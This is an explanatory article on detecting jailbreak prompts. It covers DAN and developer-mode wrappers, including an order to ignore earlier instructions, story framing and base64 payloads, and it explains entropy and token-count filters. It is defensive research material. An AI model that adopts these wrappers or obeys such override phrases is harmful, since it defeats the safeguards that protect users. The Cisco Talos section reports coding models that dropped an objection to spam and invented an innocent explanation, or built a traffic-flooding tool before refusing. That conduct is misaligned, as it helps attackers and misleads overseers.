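# Detecting jailbreak prompts: personas, developer modes, encoded payloads and disguised requests

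## What a jailbreak detector decides and how it is scored

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request that its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Users began sharing such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have trained their models against them ever since. A jailbreak detector, also called a guardrail or safety filter, is software that adds a further defence, outside the model's own training, by flagging or blocking jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for keeping the detector separate. Retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, whereas a company can retrain a small classifier every week.

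### Safety training and refusal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical training process in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good example answers so that it responds as an assistant. Finally, people compare its replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly.

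Developers also use the later stages for safety training, rewarding the model for declining certain requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal. The tendency to refuse is learned, and it can weaken when a prompt looks unlike anything in that training.

### Wrapper and payload

A typical jailbreak consists of a payload, which is the forbidden request, and a wrapper, which is the rest of the prompt and is meant to get the payload answered. Piet and colleagues call the wrapper an exploit and write the whole prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, the exploit *e* joined to the payload *p*.

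Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks "Who is the murderer?", but it answers when the reader puts a paragraph before the question asking it to play a gossiping librarian who spoils every plot. The question is the payload, and the added paragraph is the wrapper. If the same wrapper also works with "Does the detective survive?" and many other questions, it is a universal jailbreak. The reader could instead write the question in a cipher that the chatbot can decode, which would make it an encoded payload.

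Real collections of jailbreak prompts mix several kinds of text. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in an earlier dataset, JailbreakHub. They found 866 universal wrappers with no payload and only 72 with one. More than a thousand of the others were single-purpose role-play stories, and the rest included harmful requests with no wrapper and prompts that were harmless or borderline.

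### Three questions about one prompt

Detectors and the datasets behind them often fail to distinguish three questions: whether the requested content is harmful, whether the user is trying to defeat the model's rules, and whether the attempt succeeded. The answers can differ, as in the example of the publisher's chatbot, where plot endings stand in for harmful content.

| Prompt | Reply | Forbidden content requested? | Attempt to defeat the rules? | Attempt succeeded? |
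|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the murderer?" | Refusal | Yes | No | No attempt |
| Librarian wrapper, then "Who is the murderer?" | Refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Librarian wrapper, then "Who is the murderer?" | Names the butler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Librarian wrapper, then "When did the novel appear?" | Gives the year | No | Yes | No, nothing forbidden came out |

The correct result for the prompt about the publication year depends on what the detector is meant to catch. A filter for forbidden content should let it through, while a detector that looks for wrappers should flag it.

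Some moderation models answer these questions separately. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a model with separate outputs for a harmful prompt, a harmful reply and a refusal. In *GLiGuard* (2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues added a label for the jailbreak strategy, then tested a rule that marked a prompt unsafe if the model either judged it harmful or detected any jailbreak strategy in it. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right, on a scale up to 100. The rule raised F1 from 99.0 to 99.3 on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, but lowered it from 69.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The average over five benchmarks fell from 87.7 to 87.3. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the drop to extra false positives and leave the rule out of their default settings. The effect is small, and part of it may come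 from the scoring. These benchmarks record whether a request is harmful, so flagging a harmless request inside a real jailbreak counts as a mistake.

It can be hard to tell whether a jailbreak succeeded, even after reading the model's reply. The model may misread an encoded request or answer it only in part. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. When they wrote requests in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, 62% of GPT-4's replies were unclear. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses four labels (harmful, partial, refusal and confused) and counts partial answers as harmful, a rule adopted only after the results were in. Counting only the replies labelled harmful would give the same jailbreaks a lower success rate.

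Many malicious prompts fail to draw a harmful reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven models that anyone can download. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models. Only 18 drew one from all seven, so success depends on the model as well as the prompt. The measured success rate also depends on who judges the replies. In a sample of 1,050 replies, one human annotator marked 161 as harmful and another marked 103.

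However, the comparison behind the 53% figure exaggerates how often a model safely handles a harmful request. Of the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious, only 520 came from a dataset of harmful instructions. The other 2,658 came from collections of prompt injections, which need not ask for anything harmful.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, in the usual sense of the term, a third party hides instructions in a document or website it controls, and the model reads them while working for a user. For example, a web page about tea might contain an invisible line telling any AI assistant to recommend one brand, so a user who asks for a summary of the page gets an advertisement. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection. The user is often the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get around restrictions on what the model may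 produce.

People constantly confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the software developer Simon Willison complained in a blog post (Willison (2024)). NIST's official vocabulary doesn't fully prevent this, because it includes *direct* prompt injection, in which a user's instructions compete with those of the application's designer, and some jailbreaks do that. In practice, a detector has to look for jailbreaks in the user's own message and for indirect injections in retrieved pages or emails. The wording of an indirect injection may seem innocent until one considers who wrote it.

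### Two ways that safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all superseded long ago, so the jailbreak success rates they reported are out of date. The explanations remain more relevant, and NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks under the same two headings.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. One reply can usually do all three, but under *competing objectives* these goals conflict. A wrapper can make a refusal both an implausible continuation and a breach of several harmless-looking instructions, so the rest of the training works against the safety training. Persona jailbreaks such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), in which the user tells the model to play a character without rules, work this way. So do developer-mode prompts, in which the user claims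 that a special mode or authority has switched the rules off.

*Mismatched generalization* means that a model has abilities its safety training doesn't cover. This can happen because pre-training includes far more kinds of text. The standard example is base64, a notation that writes any data using 64 plain characters and turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=". GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in base64, and Wei and colleagues think it likely that its safety training contained nothing so unnatural. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% of 32 harmful prompts as written, and to 34% in a base64 version. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it mostly could not read the encoded text, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

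Results for Claude v1.3 suggest that the two weaknesses are at least partly separate. It refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. It even refused a harmless question wrapped in the same role-play prompts. But it answered 38% of the harmful prompts encoded in base64.

This remains a hypothesis about systems whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for such failures are still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds more recent support, reporting that safety training still fails on some inputs outside the patterns it covered.

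Detectors can also have the second problem. A filter that cannot decode base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Where a detector can sit

An input classifier reads only the prompt. It can stop a jailbreak before the model generates anything, but it can assess only the request and the jailbreak attempt. An output classifier reads only the reply, so it can catch harmful content whatever wrapper produced it, but it does so without seeing what the user asked. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and reply together. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system can also check a reply while the model is still writing it, and stop it partway.

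A detector can also be a probe inside the model, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing each token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that combines detectors in different positions. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which classifies them using a probe and a separate classifier together.

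Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write a pipeline with a filter on each side of the model as

Filter( LLM( Filter(P) ) )

where P is the prompt. The inner filter either passes P to the model or blocks it, and the outer filter does the same with the reply. A jailbreak succeeds only if the inner filter misses the prompt, the outer filter misses the reply, and a judge finds that the reply really does serve the harmful goal. Tests of a model without its filters leave out the first two conditions, so they may overstate how often a jailbreak would work against a deployed product.

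Adding filters can increase false alarms. If each of two filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag about 2%. Mistakes on attacks may well be related, since NIST warns that detectors built on language models can fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

### From a score to a flag

Most detectors compute a number and flag whatever lies beyond a threshold. Perplexity is one such number. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it counts as a surface feature, meaning a property that software can measure without understanding the text. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N,

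perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Take a text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Had every token had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would have been 1,000. Ordinary prose tends to score low and strings of random-looking characters high, which is why NIST lists perplexity among the proposed ways to detect attacks. The value depends on the model that does the predicting, so a threshold set with one model does not carry over to another.

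Any threshold produces two kinds of error, and two rates describe them:

- The true positive rate is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags.

Making a detector more sensitive raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so the first means little without the second. One classifier that Piet and colleagues trained caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 95.8% at 0.1%. The true positive rate also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, another of their monitors caught 81.5% of all attempts but 95.9% of those that drew a harmful reply.

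### Base rates

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of all prompts that are jailbreaks. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector that catches 99% of them flags 990. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of its flags are right. At 0.1%, it flags 999 harmless prompts, and about half of its flags are right. For 90% of its flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

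In general, with base rate b,

share of flags that are right = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The formula also shows why benchmark results can mislead. On a test set that is half jailbreaks, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be right in 99% of its flags.

Real base rates are hard to find. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot, which is a little under 0.3%. They examined only the prompts that got a toxic reply from a test model, so the true share was probably higher. At a base rate of 0.3%, a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in more than three quarters of its flags.

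Deployed systems therefore aim for false positive rates well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Even if every flag had been a mistake, the false positive rate would have been only about 0.05%. However, the system looks for a narrow class of content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector for every kind of forbidden request would have many more borderline cases.

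A measured false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) uses 560,144 clearly benign prompts, excluding mild profanity and role-play templates, and describes the resulting rates as a lower bound for real traffic. Xin and colleagues made a harder test by pairing each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. A detector that reacts mainly to topic words could do very well on the first set but badly on the pairs.

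## Personas, developer modes and other wrappers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Their collection, JailbreakHub, covers the first year after ChatGPT's release, when DAN and developer mode appeared. The chatbots of that year are no longer in use, but later lists of jailbreak techniques still include the same methods.

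### How JailbreakHub found and grouped jailbreaks

The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Shen and colleagues relied mainly on users' own tags to decide which prompts were jailbreaks. As a check, three people labelled 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts from the collection, and they agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). Kappa measures agreement among the labellers, not whether the tags were right, and Piet and colleagues later found that many prompts labelled as jailbreaks had no reusable wrapper. Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the collection, but that share is not a guide to ordinary traffic, since one of the forums and one of the websites existed only for sharing jailbreaks.

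To sort the 1,405 jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues compared each one with every other. They used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A common way to convert it into a similarity is

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

For example, four replacements turn "librarian" into "barbarian". Both words have nine letters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts whenever their similarity exceeded 0.5. Only 0.457% of the 986,310 possible pairs met this threshold, giving about 4,500 links. The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into 131 communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few between them. Eleven of these communities had nine or more prompts.

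This method groups prompts by wording, not meaning. It would link "librarian" to "barbarian" but not to "archivist". Each community therefore consists of copies and edits of much the same text, and the same device can appear in several communities. For example, the name DAN is among the top ten keywords in four of the 11 largest communities. Shen and colleagues named these communities after reading the prompts in them.

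| Community | Main device | Some top keywords | Average tokens | First and last seen in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Developer mode, with several other devices | developer mode, enabled | 934 | 8 Feb – 15 Nov |
| Toxic | No restrictions, and profanity in every sentence | aim, niccolo, illegal | 514 | 11 Mar – 7 Dec |
| Basic | The original DAN character | dan, anything, tokens | 426 | 8 Jan – 11 Oct |
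| Start Prompt | A special opening prompt that sets the model's behaviour | dan, must, lucy | 1,122 | 10 Feb – 20 Oct |
| Exception | A claim that the usual ethical rules do not apply to this conversation | explicit, char, continuing | 588 | 16 Aug – 17 Dec |
| Anarchy | A demand for unethical or amoral replies | anarchy, alphabreak, unethical | 328 | 3 Apr – 9 Sep |
| Narrative | Answers in the form of a narrative | rpg, player, actions | 1,050 | 28 May – 18 Dec |
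| Opposite | Two roles, the second contradicting the first | second way, character, betterdan | 454 | 8 Jan – 20 Aug |
| Guidelines | New guidelines in place of the developer's | guidelines, persongpt, antigpt | 496 | 16 Feb – 6 Sep |
| Fictional | Invented characters and places | forest, house, evil twin | 647 | 9 Mar – 29 Nov |
| Virtualization | A fictional world that contains the other devices | respond, format, world | 850 | 28 Feb – 7 May |

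Across the collection, jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of other prompts (roughly 370 tokens). The typical Anarchy prompt was therefore shorter than the typical harmless one. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. However, longer prompts did not clearly work better. The correlation between length and success was 0.156, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

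### DAN and other characters

In the most typical prompt of the Basic community, the user tells ChatGPT to become DAN, a character who has broken free of the usual limits on AI, and repeats that DAN need not follow OpenAI's rules. The user also gives DAN ten imaginary tokens, which are points in a game rather than the units of text that a model reads. DAN loses five for every refusal and gains five for every answer in character. The user promises to point out when ChatGPT breaks character and orders it to return to the role each time. A version for the publisher's chatbot would give the gossiping librarian a name, a starting score and a penalty for every ending she kept secret.

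The penalties have no real consequences for the model. If they have an effect, it is probably because they add instructions that a refusal would break, which fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives.

A detector can look for the character's name repeated throughout such a prompt, commands addressed to the model, kinds of reply the model must avoid, a running score, and capital letters for emphasis. But prompts for harmless role-playing games have many of the same features, and Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to these prompts.

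In the Opposite community, the user sets up one role that answers normally and another that always contradicts it, so if the first role declines a request, the second has to grant it. This wrapper can also be recognized from the reply, which has two parts. The sign of a Toxic prompt is bad language in the reply. An automatic scorer rated more than 22% of the replies to Toxic prompts as toxic, and more than 13% of those to Opposite prompts, but only 0.01% of those to Basic prompts. A filter for abusive language would therefore almost never catch the original DAN, even when the reply contained forbidden advice in polite words.

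### Developer mode

Developer-mode prompts dominate the Advanced community. At 934 tokens on average, they are more than twice as long as Basic prompts, because their writers stack several devices:

- an order to ignore all earlier instructions
- a claim that a privileged developer mode is now active
- a false explanation of why the model has never heard of this mode, namely that its training data ends too early
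- an order to make up an answer whenever the model does not know one

A model that obeys the order to make things up may produce a fluent but wrong answer, so anyone judging the replies should take that order into account. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), an earlier classification of jailbreaks, also found that users often combined claims of privilege with role play.

Nearly all the community's top keywords are variations on "developer mode enabled". The prompts are close copies of one another, scoring 0.878 on a measure of how tightly a community's members connect, compared with 0.463 for the Exception community. A detector could probably catch many developer-mode prompts by comparing them with stored examples, but this would be harder with Exception prompts. Users wrote developer-mode prompts for earlier versions of ChatGPT, but 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak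 via "Split Mode" Response Requests* reports that a prompt of this kind worked on several other developers' models, including DeepSeek R1 and Grok.

### Fictional worlds, exceptions and narratives

Other users change the setting rather than the model's identity. In the Virtualization community, users first describe a fictional world, for example by asking the model to act as a simulated computer, and then place all their other demands inside it. Users of Exception prompts claim that the conversation is exempt from the ethical rules that normally apply to an AI. Users of Narrative prompts ask for every answer as a narrative and borrow terms such as "player" and "action" from role-playing games. Narrative prompts are especially hard to distinguish from genuine requests for fiction by wording alone.

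A wrapper can also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise fulfil. GPT-3.5 readily wrote a series of political campaign emails when Shen and colleagues asked directly, but it declined under an Exception prompt because the prompt had given its character a different purpose. This is one reason some wrappers lowered the success rate on questions the model would have answered anyway.

### How the communities spread and faded

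Most communities stayed small. Those with fewer than nine prompts typically had two user accounts, drew on two sources and lasted 42 days, while the large ones had more than 20 accounts and lasted about 200 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread and modify a prompt once it proves effective. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept working on them for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

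New wrappers usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The first Basic prompt appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and Discord about a month later. Anarchy took much longer, 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it in public, where it would be easier to detect. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of new jailbreaks. The Exception and Narrative communities appeared only on one website, FlowGPT, so a team that collected examples only from Reddit would have missed them.

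Shen and colleagues put 390 forbidden questions to GPT-3.5, both alone and inside prompts from the 11 large communities. Without a wrapper, the March 2023 version answered 41.0% of the questions, many of them on legal, financial or political matters that OpenAI's policy restricted. Wrappers raised the average to 68.5%, and the most effective one raised it to 99.8%. A sample of 129 prompts from the smaller communities averaged 64.4%, so training a detector only on popular wrappers would leave out many effective ones.

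The version that OpenAI released in November 2023 answered 41.6% of the questions when they were asked on their own, but only 10.3% when they were placed in the large communities' wrappers. It also refused to do harmless arithmetic when the request was placed in a wrapper that had stopped working. OpenAI had evidently not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. Shen and colleagues suspect that it had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the wrappers, although rewording the prompts weakened its effect. The Basic community had already died out by then, after a last prompt in October, and Shen and colleagues think developers' repeated fixes may be the reason.

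### Stealthy wrappers

Most of the wrappers described so far mention rules, if only to deny or replace them. A stealthy wrapper avoids mentioning rules by nesting the request in an ordinary-looking task, such as writing a story or completing some code, so that the forbidden content would appear as part of the finished work. For example, a reader of the detective novel might ask the publisher's chatbot for a scene in which the detective, now retired, tells her niece how she solved the case. This request doesn't mention a persona, a special mode or a refusal, so to recognise it, a detector has to work out what a completed answer would contain.

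Hiding a request in this way can also confuse the model. In tests for *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, ChatGPT sometimes responded to a request written as a program by explaining how the program worked. Developers can also fix the model's response to particular versions of this disguise. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) describes retrying a published jailbreak that disguised requests as programming tasks. ChatGPT now spelled out the hidden request and flagged it as possibly toxic. That result covers one method on one chatbot, so it is weak evidence about stories, translations or the many other tasks that can contain a request.

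### Encoding as an added layer

An encoding changes the notation of a payload, while a persona or a story changes the context around it. Users can therefore combine an encoding with any of these wrappers. The reader could write the librarian paragraph in plain English and "Who is the murderer?" in base64, or encode the question and ask for the answer as a scene from a novel. A detector that assigns each prompt to one category would have to label the first example either a persona jailbreak or an encoded payload, when it is both. Separate checks for the encoding and the wrapper avoid this problem. They also help when one check fails, because the detector can still read the librarian paragraph even if it cannot decode the question.

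### Seven families of technique

Several researchers have tried to classify jailbreaks by technique. In *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues sorted 448 jailbreaks that people had shared online into five categories and ten patterns. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues merged earlier schemes into seven families. They applied these to 1,364 conversations from an exercise in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian language model.

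| Family | Typical devices | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Role play, stories, harmless-sounding contexts | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Orders to ignore earlier instructions or never refuse | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracting tasks, split requests, very long prompts | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 14.4% |
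| Data poisoning | False premises, gradual escalation over several turns | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Ciphers, misspellings, rare languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claimed administrator or developer modes | 100 | 11.0% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, but Giarrusso and colleagues use it for misleading material in the conversation. The counts add up to 2,296 because most conversations combined several techniques. One successful conversation can therefore count towards three or four families, which makes the success rates hard to compare. But students who simply asked for what they wanted succeeded in only 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%), a lower rate than for any family. Encoding had the lowest rate of the seven families. Minerva's small size may be part of the reason, as GPT-3.5 also resisted base64 mainly by failing to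 read it.

DAN succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). Giarrusso and colleagues call it the most effective combined strategy once they exclude one unusually easy task. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 53%, and results from a small research model are a poor guide to how well DAN would work on a current commercial one. The most widely used technique was the taxonomy's "benign context framing", in which the user presents a request as academic research, an experiment or a game. It overlaps heavily with stealthy wrappers. Of the 48 students, 36 used benign framing on its own, and it was the only technique that contributed to at least one success on each of the nine tasks.

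A prompt in one of JailbreakHub's communities can fall into several of the taxonomy's seven families. A developer-mode prompt belongs to one community because its copies share the same wording. In the taxonomy, its claimed mode is privilege escalation, its order to ignore earlier instructions is goal conflict, and its story about the training data comes closest to data poisoning. Communities suit a detector that compares new prompts with known examples, while the taxonomy can be used to describe prompts with new wording.

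Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help by asking GPT-5 to spot the jailbreak attempts in 91 successful jailbreak conversations. It found 60 without the taxonomy and 71 with it. Because the test included no harmless conversations, it doesn't show how many of those GPT-5 would have flagged, and a longer list of suspicious techniques could easily raise that number. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, its average recall (the share of correct labels it found) was only 0.26 for the seven families.

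### What attackers write now

Criminals may write prompts differently from students and hobbyists. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of logs that real attackers left on computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The team found no sophisticated encoding. Mostly, the attackers said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. Many claimed to own the equipment they were targeting. Others described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a job into parts that looked harmless on their own.

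One operator wanted to send millions of emails to people who had never signed up for the service. The model objected that this was close to phishing. When the operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that suggested otherwise.

A user who claims to have permission is saying that the request is acceptable under the rules, not that the rules are off, as in a developer-mode prompt. In the seven-family taxonomy, this claim would fall under persuasion or harmless-sounding context. It may also be outside the message that a detector reads. One fraudster stored a blanket authorisation in the model's long-term memory, where it applied to every later session. Personas are also still in use. Another attacker used configuration files to give an agent the persona of a criminal hacker.

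The models did sometimes refuse requests. One refused to keep improving a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had built a working version. When another request, to look for weaknesses in an app that runs inside the messenger Telegram, was refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. A detector run by the first model's provider cannot monitor what the attacker does with the second one.

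Cisco Talos doesn't say how many logs it read, and it could read only those that attackers had failed to remove or protect. All its cases involve hacking, fraud or spam, and many of the requests have legitimate uses in security work. Claims of permission may be less useful for other kinds of forbidden requests that few people could plausibly have permission to make.

The main difficulty for a detector is that a claim of permission may be true. In one log, an apparently legitimate researcher listed which systems a bug-bounty programme allowed outsiders to test, which were off limits and what it paid for each kind of flaw. An attacker could write much the same text. Someone who tells the publisher's chatbot "I'm the book's editor, so you can tell me who did it" may really be the editor. Some models in the logs would not go further without evidence from outside the conversation, such as the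 programme's web page or a written agreement.

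## Finding encoded text in a prompt

Even without decoding a payload or identifying its encoding, a detector may be able to detect that part of the prompt is not ordinary language. It can test which characters the text contains, how evenly they occur, or how a tokenizer splits the text. Much of the practical experience with the first two tests comes from secret scanners, which search software for passwords and access keys that programmers accidentally left in it.

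### Pattern rules for base64 and hexadecimal

Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, using the capital and small letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash. If the data run out partway through the last group of four, one or two equals signs pad it. A base64 rule can therefore look for an unbroken run of these characters whose length, with any padding, is divisible by four. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters, using the digits and the letters A to F, so a rule for it looks for an even number of those characters.

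Any unaccented English word whose length is divisible by four, such as "test" or "detector", is valid base64, and "decade" and "facade" are valid hexadecimal. In base64, the letters of "test" have the values 45, 30, 44 and 45, which together make the bytes 181, 235 and 45. No character in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, can begin with the byte 181, so the result is not text.

A minimum length removes most single words, but not everything else. The file path "usr/local/share/docs" has 20 characters, all of them in the base64 alphabet. A high minimum also misses short payloads. The question to the publisher's chatbot, "Who is the murderer?", takes up only 28 characters in base64:

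V2hvIGlzIHRoZSBtdXJkZXJlcj8=

A rule that ignored anything shorter than 32 characters would overlook it.

### Character entropy

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess a character drawn at random from a string. If p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c, then

entropy = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

in bits per character, where the sum runs over the different characters in the string. The string "aaaaaa111111" has an entropy of 1 bit, while 12 different characters in a row have about 3.6. The most that an alphabet of 64 characters allows is 6 bits, and hexadecimal allows 4.

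Malware analysts have used entropy to find hidden code. *Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (2016) cites averages of 4.34 bits per byte for plain text and 7.17 for encrypted programs. Those figures are for raw bytes, whose entropy can reach 8 bits per byte. Base64 represents the same data with only 64 characters, which brings its entropy closer to that of plain text. According to *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013), entropy reliably distinguishes base64-encoded random data from plain text only when there are at least 100 bytes to measure.

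The murderer question shows the difficulty with short strings. Its entropy is 3.5 bits in English and 4.45 in base64. The open-source secret scanner tartufo sets its default limit at 75% of the maximum entropy for each alphabet, which is 4.5 bits for base64. The encoded question falls just below that. No string of fewer than 23 characters can reach 4.5 bits, because it doesn't contain enough different characters.

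Entropy is also the wrong measure for several simple encodings. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, which leaves the entropy unchanged, as does reversing the text. Text written as zeros, ones and spaces has an entropy below 1.6 bits per character, far lower than English.

Secret scanners usually combine several conditions. One rule in GitGuardian's *generic high entropy secret* detector requires 16 to 1,024 permitted characters, an entropy of at least 3 bits, and a nearby variable name such as "token" or "secret". Such combinations can keep false alarms rare in ordinary code. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports that a scanner using patterns and an entropy test raised only ten alarms on 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, though all ten were false. The entropy test caused one, by matching a list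 of the characters allowed in web addresses. On artificial examples, the same scanner was the least precise of those compared, because the examples contained too many bare base64 strings. But a prompt filter has to find bare strings, because a user hiding a payload has no reason to put a name like "secret" next to it.

### Why encoded text breaks into more tokens

In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) proposed a different test, based on the tokenizer that prepares text for the model. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, developers start with single bytes, find the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large training text, and add the joined pair as a new token. They repeat the count with the new token included until the vocabulary is as large as they want.

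If a tokenizer's training text is "the thin thief", the most common pair is "t" and "h", which occurs three times, so the first new token is "th". The next is "thi", which occurs twice. After these two merges, "thin" takes two tokens, "thi" and "n". A Caesar cipher with a shift of three turns "thin" into "wklq", which contains no merged pair, so it takes four tokens.

Real vocabularies hold 100,000 tokens or more, including many whole words, but text that was rare in the training data still breaks into more and shorter pieces. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Roberts, Han and Albanie replaced the characters of an English essay at random, a few at a time, and the average number of characters per token fell steeply.

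The test therefore needs only a division:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

The filter flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token is below a threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan use a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as an example. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Encoded with a Caesar cipher, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the encoded version.

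### Accuracy on English prompts

To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Including the originals, they had about 120,000 prompts. For each of four tokenizers, they then chose the threshold that best separated the originals from all the encoded versions.

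| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Threshold | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each other encoding | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The filter also worked on prompts as short as about three tokens, where entropy is of little use.

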